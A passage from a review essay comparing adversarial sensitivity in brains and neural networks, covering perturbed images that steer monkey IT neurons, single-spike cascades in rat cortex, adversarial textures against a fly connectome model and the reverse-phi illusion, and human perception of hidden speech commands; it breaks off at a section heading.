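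The theory is a simplification. Encoding models in this field usually use ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so reduces the problem, though it may not remove it. The theory alone also doesn't explain why adversarial training helps. It probably helps because robust networks have few features that faint, fine patterns can change much, so errors in the weights matter less.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* found a similar split in models of the human brain. It fitted encoding models to brain scans of four people, in regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places. Standard networks predicted the scans about as well as robust ones. Yet a perturbation with a norm of 5 could push a standard model's prediction for the face region far outside the usual range, while a shuffled version of the same perturbation had little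 effect. The robust models' predictions changed much less. Perturbations made for one standard model often failed on another, so these models can't all be right about which small changes matter to the brain. The perturbations were tested only on the models, so it is unknown how the four people's brains would have responded.

Given these results, a failed attack is only limited evidence that neurons are robust. A researcher who had attacked IT only with standard encoding models would have concluded that its neurons are much less sensitive to small perturbations than they are. The models' excellent predictions on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the error.

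### Steering several sites at once

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a robust model to try a harder task, which was to shift the activity of a group of IT sites in a pattern chosen in advance without changing the rest of the group's activity. They ran six experiments in three monkeys, typically with about ten sites in each. On one day they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted the model and computed perturbations for new photographs, and the next day they tested the perturbations.

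The responses of ten sites to a picture are ten numbers, which define a point in a ten-dimensional space. A perturbation moves this point by some vector Δ. If u is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the intended effect is Δ · u. The researchers defined the side effect as

‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

where n is the number of sites. They first rescaled the responses so that natural photographs produce a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. About four standard deviations then cover the normal range.

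One experiment used perturbed photographs to try to raise the response at one of seven recording sites without changing the other six. Responses at the three sites targeted in turn rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, while those at the other sites typically changed very little. The first site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to the original photographs and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. The effect was less extreme at the third site, where the new average of 152 was still within the original range of 27 to 164.

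For more general patterns, which involved up to five sites at once, the typical intended shift was 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.5 times the unintended shift for a single picture. When the researchers first averaged the shifts over many pictures, the intended shift was nearly five times the unintended one, because the unintended shifts pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out.

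The side effects are small only when measured per direction. Dividing the total unintended movement by √(n − 1) gives the typical shift in each remaining direction, which is about 1.1 standard deviations for a single picture. A group of ten sites has nine remaining directions, and the unintended movement across all of them totals about 3.2, slightly more than the intended movement. The control is still real, since the movement in the chosen direction is far larger than in a typical other direction. The choice of patterns also helped, because in three of the four experiments behind the 2.7 figure, eight of the ten patterns were those the model had predicted would be easiest to produce.

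The method also worked under conditions closer to natural viewing. The monkeys saw eight parts of a scene in a row, each for about 180 milliseconds, roughly as if their eyes were moving across it. The typical shift was 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 in a matched test with separate photographs. But each picture needed its own perturbation. When the researchers used the model to look for one fixed pattern that would work on any photograph, it predicted practically no effect.

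Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye and did not test observers. Their search penalised side effects on the neurons but not the size of the perturbation. The results therefore can't be compared on the same scale with those of Guo and colleagues, and they are better evidence of how precisely a picture can control IT than of how small a change is enough to affect it.

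### Face neurons and larger changes

Unlike these experiments, *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020) examined monkeys' choices about what they saw as well as their neurons. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues fitted a ResNet-101 network to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then altered images of human faces until the network's predicted responses resembled the neurons' responses to monkey faces.

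The effect on the brain was judged with a simple classifier trained to tell human faces from monkey faces using only the recorded activity. For the monkey whose neurons had been modelled, it correctly labelled about 97% of unaltered human faces. At the highest level of alteration, it labelled 32% of the altered human faces as monkey faces, compared with 3% after random noise of the same size and 7% after blending the face with a monkey's. An attack on the ResNet alone, without the neural data, gave 0%. The pictures altered using the neural data gave rates of 35% and 38% when tested on neurons in two other monkeys.

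The pictures also changed behaviour. Two monkeys that had learned to sort faces on a touchscreen classified 56% and 46% of the most altered human faces as monkeys, but misclassified only about 5% of unaltered faces. People often changed their answers too.

These changes were much larger than those in the experiment on single sites. The paper's maximum corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 15 for a 224 by 224 pixel picture, but Guo and colleagues put the range at 21 to 43, as does the revised version of the paper, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. Perturbations this large may simply have redrawn the faces, as those in the experiments on people probably did with the animals.

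The revised version gives good evidence for this reading by adding methods that use no knowledge of the brain. The most effective way to turn a monkey face into a human one was to align it with a similar human face and blend the two. This changed the category in the neural recordings for 69% of pictures, but blur and noise also scored so high in this direction that Yuan and colleagues chose not to interpret the neural results. Blending was also the best way to turn random patterns into faces, at 91%. For turning human faces into monkey faces, the method based on neurons reached 19%, and a network trained to translate one kind of picture into another reached 21%. A model of the brain was clearly the best tool only for changing people's answers from human to monkey.

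Perturbations computed on 14 networks had practically no effect on the monkeys' neurons, even at the largest size. The networks changed half of their answers at perturbation norms of about 2 to 3, while people needed norms of about 36 to 42 with the best available method. The paper describes this as a factor of more than 100, but it measures size by squared error; in terms of the norm, the factor is between 11 and 19. Yuan and colleagues note that even this is probably too high, because optimising a perturbation is much easier for a network than for a brain.

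At this perturbation size, the images that shifted the monkeys' neural responses towards the wrong category also tended to mislead people. The correlation was as high as the differences between individuals allow.

### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Smaller perturbations seem to affect IT responses more than they affect perception. A norm of about 4 is enough to overturn an IT site's preference, and some response is measurable at a norm of 1. Yet people don't report a different object at these sizes, and at a norm of 1 they can hardly tell that anything has changed. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, because recognition is thought to depend more directly on IT than on any other stage of the ventral stream.

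They offer two explanations. Recognition may only seem robust because researchers have never searched hard enough for the perturbations that would break it. Alternatively, some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area that identifies the object.

There is some evidence so far that people's answers are less sensitive to perturbations than single IT sites are. Perturbations from robust networks change people's answers at a norm of 30. People began to be swayed at a norm of 9, which is still more than twice the norm needed to overturn the preference of an average IT site. However, nobody had fitted those networks to a human brain, so a better model might change people's answers at a lower norm.

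The second explanation may not need a special mechanism. Suppose a later area averages N sites that respond alike to natural pictures. If all the sites are most sensitive to the same perturbation, it shifts the average as much as it shifts any single site. If they are most sensitive to unrelated perturbations, the most effective perturbation of the same size shifts the average only 1/√N as much. With 100 sites, the average would be ten times as stable as a single site.

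The recordings by Gaziv and colleagues partly fit this account. Some perturbations raised the response at one site while barely changing six others, which would be impossible if all seven had the same weak point. But other perturbations moved several sites together, so a combined attack can still exploit their weak points. Averaging over many units doesn't guarantee robustness either. A standard network also combines thousands of units to reach its answer, and a perturbation computed to change that answer can move many of them at once. Whether averaging protects IT depends on whether a small perturbation can do the same there. Perturbations aimed at one site, or at ten out of roughly 10 million neurons, can't settle that.

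Gaziv and colleagues also suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to nearly the same percept, in which case there may be no error to correct. IT neurons also carry information about size, position and texture, and a later area that identifies the object could be insensitive to some of the changes that a perturbation causes. These changes might still affect areas that use IT activity for other purposes, such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Gaziv and colleagues speculate that adjusted images could change a person's mental state in this way.

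Part of the puzzle may come from differences in how researchers measure IT responses and human perception. The effect of a perturbation of norm 1 on IT is an average over many photographs and presentations, and could easily be lost in the noise on a single presentation, while people in the detection test had to judge each pair after one brief look. Both monkey experiments on small changes also counted spikes only up to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so they would have missed any later correction.

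Brain imaging in people provides weak evidence for the same conclusion as the recordings. *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) reports scans of 14 people using functional MRI, which tracks neural activity indirectly through blood flow. The participants saw 48 pictures of faces and objects in four versions: unaltered, with random noise, and with perturbations from two attacks that made a network classify the pictures as "gibbon". For each version, the researchers calculated how much the patterns of brain activity differed between every pair of pictures, then compared these sets of differences across versions. They did the same for the network.

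The attacks and the random noise produced slightly but significantly different patterns, both in people and in the network, but only the network's answers got worse. Han and colleagues conclude that the visual system may represent adversarial pictures differently without affecting what people experience. But the task was too easy to reveal a subtle change in perception, because participants only had to judge whether each picture was of the same broad kind as the one before, living or not living. The attacks could also change pixel values by up to 48 levels out of 255, and it would be surprising if the visual cortex did not register visibly different textures.

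Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined how well the internal responses of networks and the human brain agree with each system's final output. One of their two kinds of image contains adversarial interference, but people still recognise the same object as in the original. They found that networks and the human brain represent adversarial images differently. However, functional MRI averages over very many neurons, so neither study can show whether single neurons in people are as sensitive as the sites in the monkey.

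Guo and colleagues propose to test their first explanation by running their daily cycle on people's answers instead of spikes, retraining a model on each day's mistakes and attacking again. A more direct test would measure neural responses and choices in the same monkey. Researchers would search for a perturbation with a norm below 5 that moves many IT sites towards their usual response to another category, and have the animal report the category while they record. Guo and colleagues used perturbations this small but did not give the monkey a recognition task, while Yuan and colleagues measured both neurons and choices but used changes several times as large.

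## Small changes made directly to the activity of neurons

Experimenters can also change the activity of neurons directly. In rat cortex, the effect of one extra spike seems to spread to so many other neurons that it soon changes the precise pattern of firing across the local network. Yet rats rarely react even when a single neuron fires a whole train of extra spikes. The spiking of neurons in a brain can therefore be very sensitive to a small change that barely affects behaviour.

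### One extra spike in rat cortex

*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimates how many further spikes one extra spike causes on average. The disturbance grows if this average is above one and dies out if it is below one. The average equals the number of neurons that receive input from a given neuron, multiplied by the probability that a single input makes one of them fire an extra spike.

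Anatomical studies put the number of connections per neuron between 1,000 and 2,000. To find the probability that one input causes an extra spike, the researchers recorded from 40 neurons in the whisker-touch area (barrel cortex) of anaesthetised rats. They injected tiny pulses of current that imitated input from another neuron. The effect of one pulse was undetectable in a single trial, but averages over many pulses showed that the probability of an extra spike rose in proportion to the injected charge. The probability was 0.019 for the charge that a typical input delivers. With 1,500 connections, one extra spike therefore causes about 28 more, give or take 13.

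If each of these caused another 28, there would be about 17 million extra spikes after five steps. In practice the growth stops much earlier. Some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, so the perturbation also prevents some spikes. Eventually it prevents spikes at the same rate as it adds them.

Because the figure of 28 is calculated, London and colleagues tested one of its consequences experimentally. Only about 4% of nearby neurons receive input from any given neuron, so the average neighbour should fire 0.019 × 0.04 = 0.00076 extra spikes. Spread over 10 to 20 milliseconds, this would raise its firing rate by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. They triggered spikes in ten neurons, using 13,000 pulses in total, and measured a rise of 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second among the neighbours. This is good evidence for the first step of the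 cascade, but support for the later steps still comes from theory and simulation.

They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts between presentations of the same stimulus, while a typical single input changes it by about 1 millivolt. Internal noise on this scale could stop a brain from using very faint patterns, and researchers have tried adding noise to artificial networks as a defence. The noise in the brain also makes precise timing difficult. To fire reliably within a given millisecond, a neuron needs its voltage to jump by about twice the noise in that time. In the recordings, such jumps occurred about once every three hours per neuron.

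London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, in which the average firing rates of large populations carry the information. They reject the opposite conclusion, that every spike must matter because it changes so much. They argue that a network's activity has limits, so if differences grow in some directions they must shrink in others. The shrinking erases the information about which extra spike started the cascade.

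### Why spike patterns diverge while average rates hold

*Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky, 1996) had already predicted this combination of unstable patterns and stable averages. In its model, strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel out. The balance arises by itself. This matters because real neurons vary too much for a mechanism that needs fine tuning, as *A theory for self-sustained balanced states* (2025) points out.

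A simpler network, from Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, shows how this works. Each neuron receives constant excitation of strength √K · I from outside, and inhibition from K other neurons, each with strength J/√K. If the neurons fire at an average rate ν, and τ is the time over which a neuron adds up its inputs, the average net input is

√K · (I − Jτν)

With 1,000 inputs, √K is about 32, so the neurons would fall silent or fire at very high rates unless the bracketed term were close to zero. Inhibition increases when the neurons fire too fast, which slows them down, and weakens when they fire too slowly, so the average rate settles near I/(Jτ).

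The fluctuations don't cancel in the same way, because the sum of K independent inputs of strength J/√K varies by an amount that doesn't depend on K. This variation determines when each neuron fires, so adding or removing one spike can alter the timing of many others while barely changing the average firing rate.

Monteforte and Wolf removed a single spike from simulated networks of this kind. One extra spike elsewhere compensated almost immediately, so the average firing rate barely changed. But the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed states grew exponentially at a rate of about 0.9Kν, where K is the number of inputs per neuron and ν is the average firing rate. With K = 1,000 and ν = 10 spikes per second, the difference more than doubled every 0.11 milliseconds until the two patterns had nothing in common.

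Much smaller disturbances usually died out. In a strictly chaotic system, even an infinitely small difference grows. This network is therefore technically stable, even though losing one spike transforms its activity. Monteforte and Wolf picture the network's possible histories as narrow tubes. After a small disturbance the network stays in its tube, but a larger one moves it into another tube, where its activity develops differently. The tubes are narrower in larger networks.

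The degree of chaos also depends on details of single neurons, such as how abruptly they start a spike. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) varied this abruptness in simulated neurons. With gradual starts, many neurons contributed to the chaos at any moment. With abrupt starts, long periods of near stability alternated with short bursts of chaos, and with extremely abrupt starts some networks became fully stable. The average rate and irregularity of firing hardly changed, so recording these properties in a real brain doesn't show how quickly a disturbance would spread there.

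### How much precise timing can still carry

The argument against precise timing is strongest for activity that the cortex generates without a rapidly changing stimulus. London and colleagues accept that a sudden stimulus can make neurons spike with millisecond precision, and they limit their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and higher-order computations. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) found that in behaving mice, over 70% of the spikes in layer 4 of barrel cortex came in periods lasting milliseconds after a whisker touched something. These responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

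Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, found that activity in a detailed simulation of rat cortex was chaotic, but that weak sensory input could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, argues that the important question is whether firing rates or individual spikes play the causal role in neural activity, and that the rate-based view has almost no support.

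Newer recordings also weaken the claim that a network immediately loses information about where a disturbance began. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to make single neurons fire a few extra spikes in the visual cortex of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the recorded neighbours fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. Because the mice were awake, anaesthesia cannot explain this spread of activity. A trained classifier could use the neighbours' activity alone to identify which of up to ten neurons had been stimulated, although this information faded quickly. The stimulus was also a short burst, which is a larger disturbance than a single spike.

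### Whether animals notice

*Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex* (Houweling and Brecht, 2008) tested whether such changes affect behaviour by stimulating single neurons in the barrel cortex of awake rats. The rats had first learned to respond with their tongues to electrical stimulation of the area. Making one neuron fire a rapid train of spikes induced a response on only 5% of trials on average. The effect varied greatly between cells. It was weak for neurons that appeared to be excitatory, and stronger but more variable for those that appeared to be inhibitory.

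Even 5% is surprising if only averages over large populations carry information. *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation* (Bernardi and Lindner, 2017) offers an explanation. In simulations, a mechanism that reads the network's activity and gives slightly more weight to certain neurons can detect the stimulation about as often as the rats did. The extra weight stands for what the rats learned in training.

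Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, measured how many neurons must be activated for an animal to notice reliably. They trained mice to lick for a reward when light activated neurons in their barrel cortex, then varied how many neurons the light activated. They fitted a curve to the results and defined the threshold as the number of neurons at which the curve had risen 10% of the way.

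| Point on the detection curve | Neurons activated |
|---|---|
| 10% (threshold) | 14 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 90% (near the maximum) | 37 |

Each activated neuron fired about ten spikes, so the mice began to detect the activation at roughly 140 extra spikes. Activity in the surrounding neurons fell further as the researchers activated more neurons, but the number of directly activated neurons predicted licking much better than this suppression did. The mice also improved with practice. Their response rate for small groups of neurons rose from 17% in one session to 28% in the next, and they improved about as much when the second session used different neurons.

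These animals had learned to report the stimulation, so responding to it was correct. The experiments show how little activity can guide a decision, but not that the same activity would make a mouse mistake one object for another.

### Stimulating inferior temporal cortex

Experiments in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) bear more directly on recognition. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used electrodes in IT to try to bias what two macaques reported seeing. For each site, they generated sequences of seven pictures that gradually varied the features the site responded to. A monkey saw a picture, with or without electrical stimulation, and chose which end of the sequence it matched.

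Researchers used an artificial network to choose the stimulation sites and pictures. The network's units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, and neighbouring units are trained to respond alike, so researchers can simulate how current spreads from an electrode. They matched the sheet to each monkey's electrodes using responses to 4,000 pictures, then searched for the combinations of site and pictures with the largest predicted effect on the monkey's choices.

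In the first experiment, combinations with larger predicted effects tended to have larger real ones, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 in the two monkeys, but stimulation did not significantly shift choices in the intended direction overall. In the second experiment, with one monkey, stimulation did significantly shift choices in that direction (p = 0.043), but the model no longer predicted which combinations would work best (correlation 0.09). Mehrer and colleagues did not test randomly chosen sites and pictures for comparison, and they attribute the lack of further tests to the deteriorating signals from the electrodes. The title's claim that the model steers behaviour is therefore promising, but the evidence for it is thin.

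The effect of stimulation may also depend on the picture in view. Mehrer and colleagues describe an epilepsy patient who saw illusory faces superimposed on whatever object was in view when researchers stimulated a face-selective region. In their model, similar stimulation turned a cat's tail into a second face in one picture and enlarged a bear's face in another. The altered pictures were reconstructed from the model's activity, so they can't show what the monkeys saw. The patient's report is better evidence that direct stimulation can change what a person sees, but an electrode on the surface of the brain affects far more than a few neurons.

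### How this differs from adversarial sensitivity

Most of these experiments did not use an adversarial search, which adapts the perturbation to a fixed system. London and colleagues added a spike to whichever neuron they happened to record from, and Dalgleish and colleagues chose neurons that light could activate. In the detection experiments, the animals instead adapted to the stimulation, because they were trained to respond to it. The macaque experiment did search for the most effective stimulation, but it chose among individual electrodes, whereas an attack on a picture can adjust 150,528 values together. None of these experiments therefore measured how much the worst possible small change in activity could do.

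Another difference is that an adversarial perturbation has to change the network's answer, while the simulations of balanced networks measured only how far the spike patterns diverged.

The experiments on extra spikes cannot be compared directly with a standard image classifier, because the classifier has no ongoing activity in which a change could keep spreading. Artificial networks with feedback connections can have such activity, so they would be a fairer comparison.

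### What the population code must do

Perception can stay stable only if later brain areas are insensitive to most of the differences that an extra spike creates. Suppose an area computes a weighted sum w · r of the spike counts r of a group of neurons, and its output depends on whether this sum exceeds a threshold. An extra spike that changes the counts by Δ changes the sum by w · Δ, so the output stays the same unless this change moves the sum across the threshold.

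As with the IT sites, averaging can achieve this if the changes in different neurons are nearly independent. If each count typically changes by s, and the changes in any two neurons have a correlation of ρ, the average of N neurons typically changes by

s · √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

If a single neuron's activity has standard deviation s, the average over 10,000 independent neurons has standard deviation s/100. With an average correlation of 0.01 between neurons, it is about s/10, no better than for 100 independent neurons. In Engelken and colleagues' simulations of balanced networks, the average correlation shrank in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. Larger balanced networks therefore continue to give steadier averages, even though their spike patterns are unpredictable.

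A more elaborate code can also be stable. In the network simulated in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, very weak noise noticeably shifted the spike times but hardly changed the accuracy of the estimate decoded from the activity. Noise 30 times stronger produced a very different pattern of activity but increased the errors only modestly.

The code must be sensitive to some small changes, because mice can learn to detect about 140 extra spikes. Those spikes add up, whereas the extra and missing spikes in a chaotic cascade mostly cancel out. An adversarial perturbation of a picture could also produce changes that add up, by pushing many neurons in the direction of w at once. A code that tolerates the brain's own chaos could therefore still be vulnerable to a perturbation found by search. Such coordination is possible on a small scale, since perturbed pictures have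 moved several IT sites together in a chosen pattern.

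## Fly motion vision, perceptual illusions and human hearing

To compute an attack on a brain directly, researchers would need to know how its neurons are connected and how strongly. Nobody has this information for the human brain, but neuroscientists have mapped the fruit fly's visual system synapse by synapse, so they can build an artificial network with the same wiring and compute its gradient exactly. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) successfully attacked such a network, called FlyNet. The attack exploited the same weakness as an illusion that misleads real flies.

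### Approaching objects with misleading surfaces

FlyNet has 45,669 model neurons and 1.51 million connections. The wiring diagram determines which neurons connect and through how many synapses, so training adjusts only 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. FlyNet's developers trained it to estimate motion in an animated film. They used no recordings from flies, yet the model neurons came to respond much as real ones do. The T4 and T5 cells, which detect light and dark edges moving in particular directions, are the most important here. For the attack, Garcia-Duran and colleagues combined parts of two trained copies, because no single copy had the right preferences in every type of T4 and T5 cell.

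FlyNet's task was to detect collisions in videos where a sphere or cube approaches for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and either hits the observer or narrowly misses. The network receives the brightness at 721 points, arranged in a hexagonal grid like that of a fly's eye. FlyNet lacks the neurons that trigger a real fly's escape, so a small, separately trained classifier uses the T4 and T5 responses to estimate the probability of a hit.

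The attack altered the pattern on the object's surface instead of the pixels of each frame, so the pattern moved and grew with the object. The search started with a black object on a collision course and adjusted its texture of 128 by 128 brightness values to make the classifier output "miss".

These changes were large. The search limited the change in ln(b/(1 − b)), where b is a point's brightness from 0 to 1. On this scale, a change of about 6 takes a point from 5% to 95% brightness, and the largest ℓ∞ budget allowed each point to change by up to 15. The textures are adversarial because a search found them, but the changes were much larger than the faint perturbations in the experiments with photographs.

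The table gives the accuracy averaged over all strengths tested. The two comparison networks have the same cell types as FlyNet, but they learned their connections without the detailed wiring diagram.

| Disturbance | FlyNet | Learned wiring, same number of connections | Learned wiring, five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the surface | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Optimised texture, ℓ∞ budget | 56.9% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
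| Optimised texture, ℓ2 budget | 37.9% | 61.6% | 53.7% |

FlyNet also coped well with flicker, fog, camera shake and noise across the whole picture, averaging at least 87% on each. Its model neurons respond gradually, which smooths out anything that changes from frame to frame. In line with this explanation, a convolutional network handled all these disturbances better when it received 5 or 10 frames at a time instead of 2. Smoothing does not help against an optimised texture, because the texture stays on the object throughout its approach.

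The comparison networks were more robust than FlyNet under every adversarial attack and in most of the other tests. The exceptions were flicker and random surface noise, where FlyNet beat the network with the same number of connections. This is evidence against the idea that a fly's wiring protects it from adversarial attacks. It is much weaker evidence that the wiring reduces robustness, because the comparison networks had far more trainable parameters (11,593 and about 1.5 million) and the researchers tested only one trained copy of each.

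FlyNet needed about a quarter of the computation of the larger comparison network. The smaller comparison network needed just as little, so the reduction comes from having few connections, not from the fly's particular arrangement of them.

### The link with the reverse-phi illusion

When a pattern of black and white stripes jumps to the right in small steps, and black and white swap places at every step, people usually see it move left. This is the reverse-phi illusion, which the psychologist Stuart Anstis discovered. In the experiments in *Rapid Motion Adaptation Reveals the Temporal Dynamics of Spatiotemporal Correlation*, people saw ordinary motion in its true direction on more than 95% of trials, and saw reverse-phi motion in the opposite direction only about 5 percentage points less often.

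Monkeys and flies show the effect too. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2021) cites recordings from two visual areas of macaques in which neurons reversed their preferred direction. In *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly* (Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues, 2017), flies walked on a floating ball surrounded by screens. They turned with ordinary motion but against reverse-phi motion at low and medium speeds. When the researchers silenced the T4 and T5 cells, the flies kept walking but no longer turned in response to either kind of motion.

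A simple theory of motion detection, the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, explains the illusion. The detector compares the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. Garcia-Duran and colleagues adapted it to approaching objects, whose images expand outward:

g(τ) = average of [Cᵢ(t − τ) · Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) · Cᵢ(t)]

Here C is the brightness at a point minus the average over the whole eye, and τ is the delay. Point i is nearer the centre of the view, and point j is its outer neighbour. The average runs over time and all such pairs. A positive g indicates expansion and a negative g contraction.

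If a bright spot with C = 1 moves outward from i to j during the delay, the first product is 1 and the second is 0, so g is 1. If the spot turns dark on the way, Cⱼ(t) is −1 and g becomes −1. A bright spot moving inward also gives −1, so the detector's output does not distinguish it from an outward-moving spot that turns dark.

A fixed texture can have a similar effect without changing colour. For example, if evenly spaced bands move outward by three quarters of a cycle during the delay, they look the same as if they had moved inward by a quarter of a cycle. Wagon wheels seem to turn backwards in films for the same reason.

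The researchers first confirmed that FlyNet is susceptible to the illusion. When they inverted the object's contrast every 0.33 seconds, the estimated probability of a hit dropped sharply at each inversion and then recovered. A second small network estimated the object's position and velocity from the responses of the same cells, and its estimates went wrong at the same moments.

They then tested whether FlyNet failed on the adversarial textures only because they were unfamiliar. Starting from a texture that caused failure, they searched for the nearest one that restored the correct answer. This new texture was just as far from anything in the training set, yet the estimates of position and velocity recovered along with the answer. Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain the failure. Changes in g closely matched changes in the errors, and when the errors were greatest, g was close to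 its value under reverse-phi.

The most convincing evidence comes from a control in which the researchers adjusted textures only to minimize g at a delay of 80 milliseconds, without using FlyNet in the search. FlyNet's estimated probability of a hit fell to about 0.3 for these textures but stayed above 0.8 for textures that maximized g. Reversing this one correlation is therefore enough to make the network fail, although other adversarial textures might work differently.

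A comparison of the activity of all 5,768 T4 and T5 cells is less persuasive. On a scale where 0 is the response to the original texture and 1 is the response to reverse-phi, the adversarial texture scored 0.20, but the restored texture, which FlyNet classified correctly, scored 0.15.

Nobody has yet shown the textures to flies. They could plausibly work, since reverse-phi motion reverses the same correlation and does mislead flies. However, Leonhardt and colleagues found that g does not fully describe what a fly computes. With broad stripes at high speed, the flies turned with reverse-phi motion again. The simple detector does not predict this, but a detector that processes light and dark signals separately and lets a little steady brightness through does. A texture designed only to lower g could therefore fail on a real fly, particularly if the texture is on a fast-approaching object. The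 neurons that trigger escape might also use the T4 and T5 signals differently from the trained classifier.

### Are illusions the brain's adversarial examples?

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that people often answer worries about adversarial examples by pointing out that illusions fool human vision too. Reverse-phi is a good test of this comparison because researchers know a lot about how it works.

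Reverse-phi and adversarial examples cause errors for a similar reason. Objects rarely swap light and dark as they move, so the correlation between neighbouring points is normally a reliable sign of direction. A stimulus that breaks this regularity produces the same mistake in nearly everyone. Rideaux and Welchman trained a small network only on moving photographs to estimate velocity, and its estimates also reversed under reverse-phi. Standard image classifiers make similar errors when they rely on fine patterns that predict the category in ordinary photographs but that an attacker can change without changing the object shown.

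Both kinds of error are also useful to researchers. According to Leonhardt and colleagues, an early observation of reverse-phi in insects helped to establish the theory of the correlation detector. Wiyatno and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples can reveal the computations inside networks in the same way.

The illusion and the textures that fooled FlyNet both involve much larger changes than the tiny perturbations that fool image classifiers. Reverse-phi turns black into white, the largest change a pixel can undergo, and anyone can see the flicker. The textures are also conspicuous. The study therefore links an illusion to a visible adversarial pattern, but doesn't show that illusions are related to tiny perturbations.

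Wichmann and Geirhos object that illusions need very particular stimuli. This applies less to reverse-phi, which works on a wide range of moving patterns and, according to *Method and software for using m-sequences to characterize parallel components*, affects virtually every animal that can see apparent motion. Its strength still depends on the conditions. In *Jumpy and Jerky*, Lorenceau and Cavanagh (2020) describe a fast-moving ring whose contrast reverses. The ring seems to follow its true path in central vision but to jump around at random in peripheral vision.

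Illusions may take more skill to invent than adversarial examples mainly because nobody can compute a brain's gradient. With a network's gradient, an attacker can often find an adversarial example in a single step. *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) searches for illusions using models that treat perception as rational inference from uncertain evidence, and reports images that fool both the models and people. A computer search can therefore produce illusions if the model is similar enough to human vision.

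Convolutional networks trained on natural images fall for some of the same brightness and colour illusions as people, according to *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). By contrast, perturbations made for standard networks barely affect people. Susceptibility to illusions therefore reveals little about whether people are also vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, the weakness that seems to separate them from networks. A brain could be subject to every known illusion and still not have this weakness. If researchers did find a tiny change that altered what people see in an ordinary photograph, it would be a new kind of illusion, which is how Elsayed and colleagues described their own pictures.

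### Speech hidden in noise

In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described a way to turn a spoken command into noise that a speech recogniser still transcribes correctly. None of their listeners could write down the words, and Carlini's team concluded that people could not understand these sounds.

Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, suspected that transcription was too hard a test. They used the same method to make 54 clips of familiar phrases such as "laughter is the best medicine". Free transcription confirmed the earlier result. People who heard each clip once wrote it down correctly 0.6% of the time, compared with 97% for clear speech, and people who could replay the clips as often as they liked never got one right.

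The researchers then ran five forced-choice experiments online, with 100 people in each. Guessing would give 50% in all of them.

| Task | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Two clips, one played backwards: which contains speech? | 70.6% |
| One clip: is it speech or not? | 62.2% |
| A phrase without its last word: which of two words comes next? | 67.6% |
| The same, but the two words appear only after the clip ends | 67.8% |
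| A spoken sum such as "six minus two": which of two answers is right? | 64.6% |

The first two tasks do not require understanding. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, so a listener might recognise the backwards clip from that alone. But the result does not depend on the new clips, because people scored 68.9% on the first task with the five original clips from 2016.

To complete a phrase, people must recognise at least one word, but one may be enough, since someone who hears "crying" can guess "milk". Lepori and Firestone also chose the 20 phrases that people had found easiest to identify as speech, and took each wrong answer at random from another phrase. As with the fooling images, random alternatives make it much easier to answer correctly from partial recognition.

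The sums are the strongest test, because every word matters. A person who caught only "minus" could still do better than chance by choosing the smaller answer. The researchers therefore looked separately at the trials where this strategy gives the wrong answer, and people still got 67.8% right. But if people guessed whenever they didn't understand a sum, a score of 64.6% means they understood only about 29% of the sums. They also knew to expect two digits and either "plus" or "minus", which leaves 110 possible sums.

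People therefore detect more in these clips than transcription suggests, but much less than the machine does. The result also provides little evidence about deep networks or small perturbations, because the recogniser was an older statistical system, not a neural network, and the method damages the speech severely.

### Small changes to ordinary sounds

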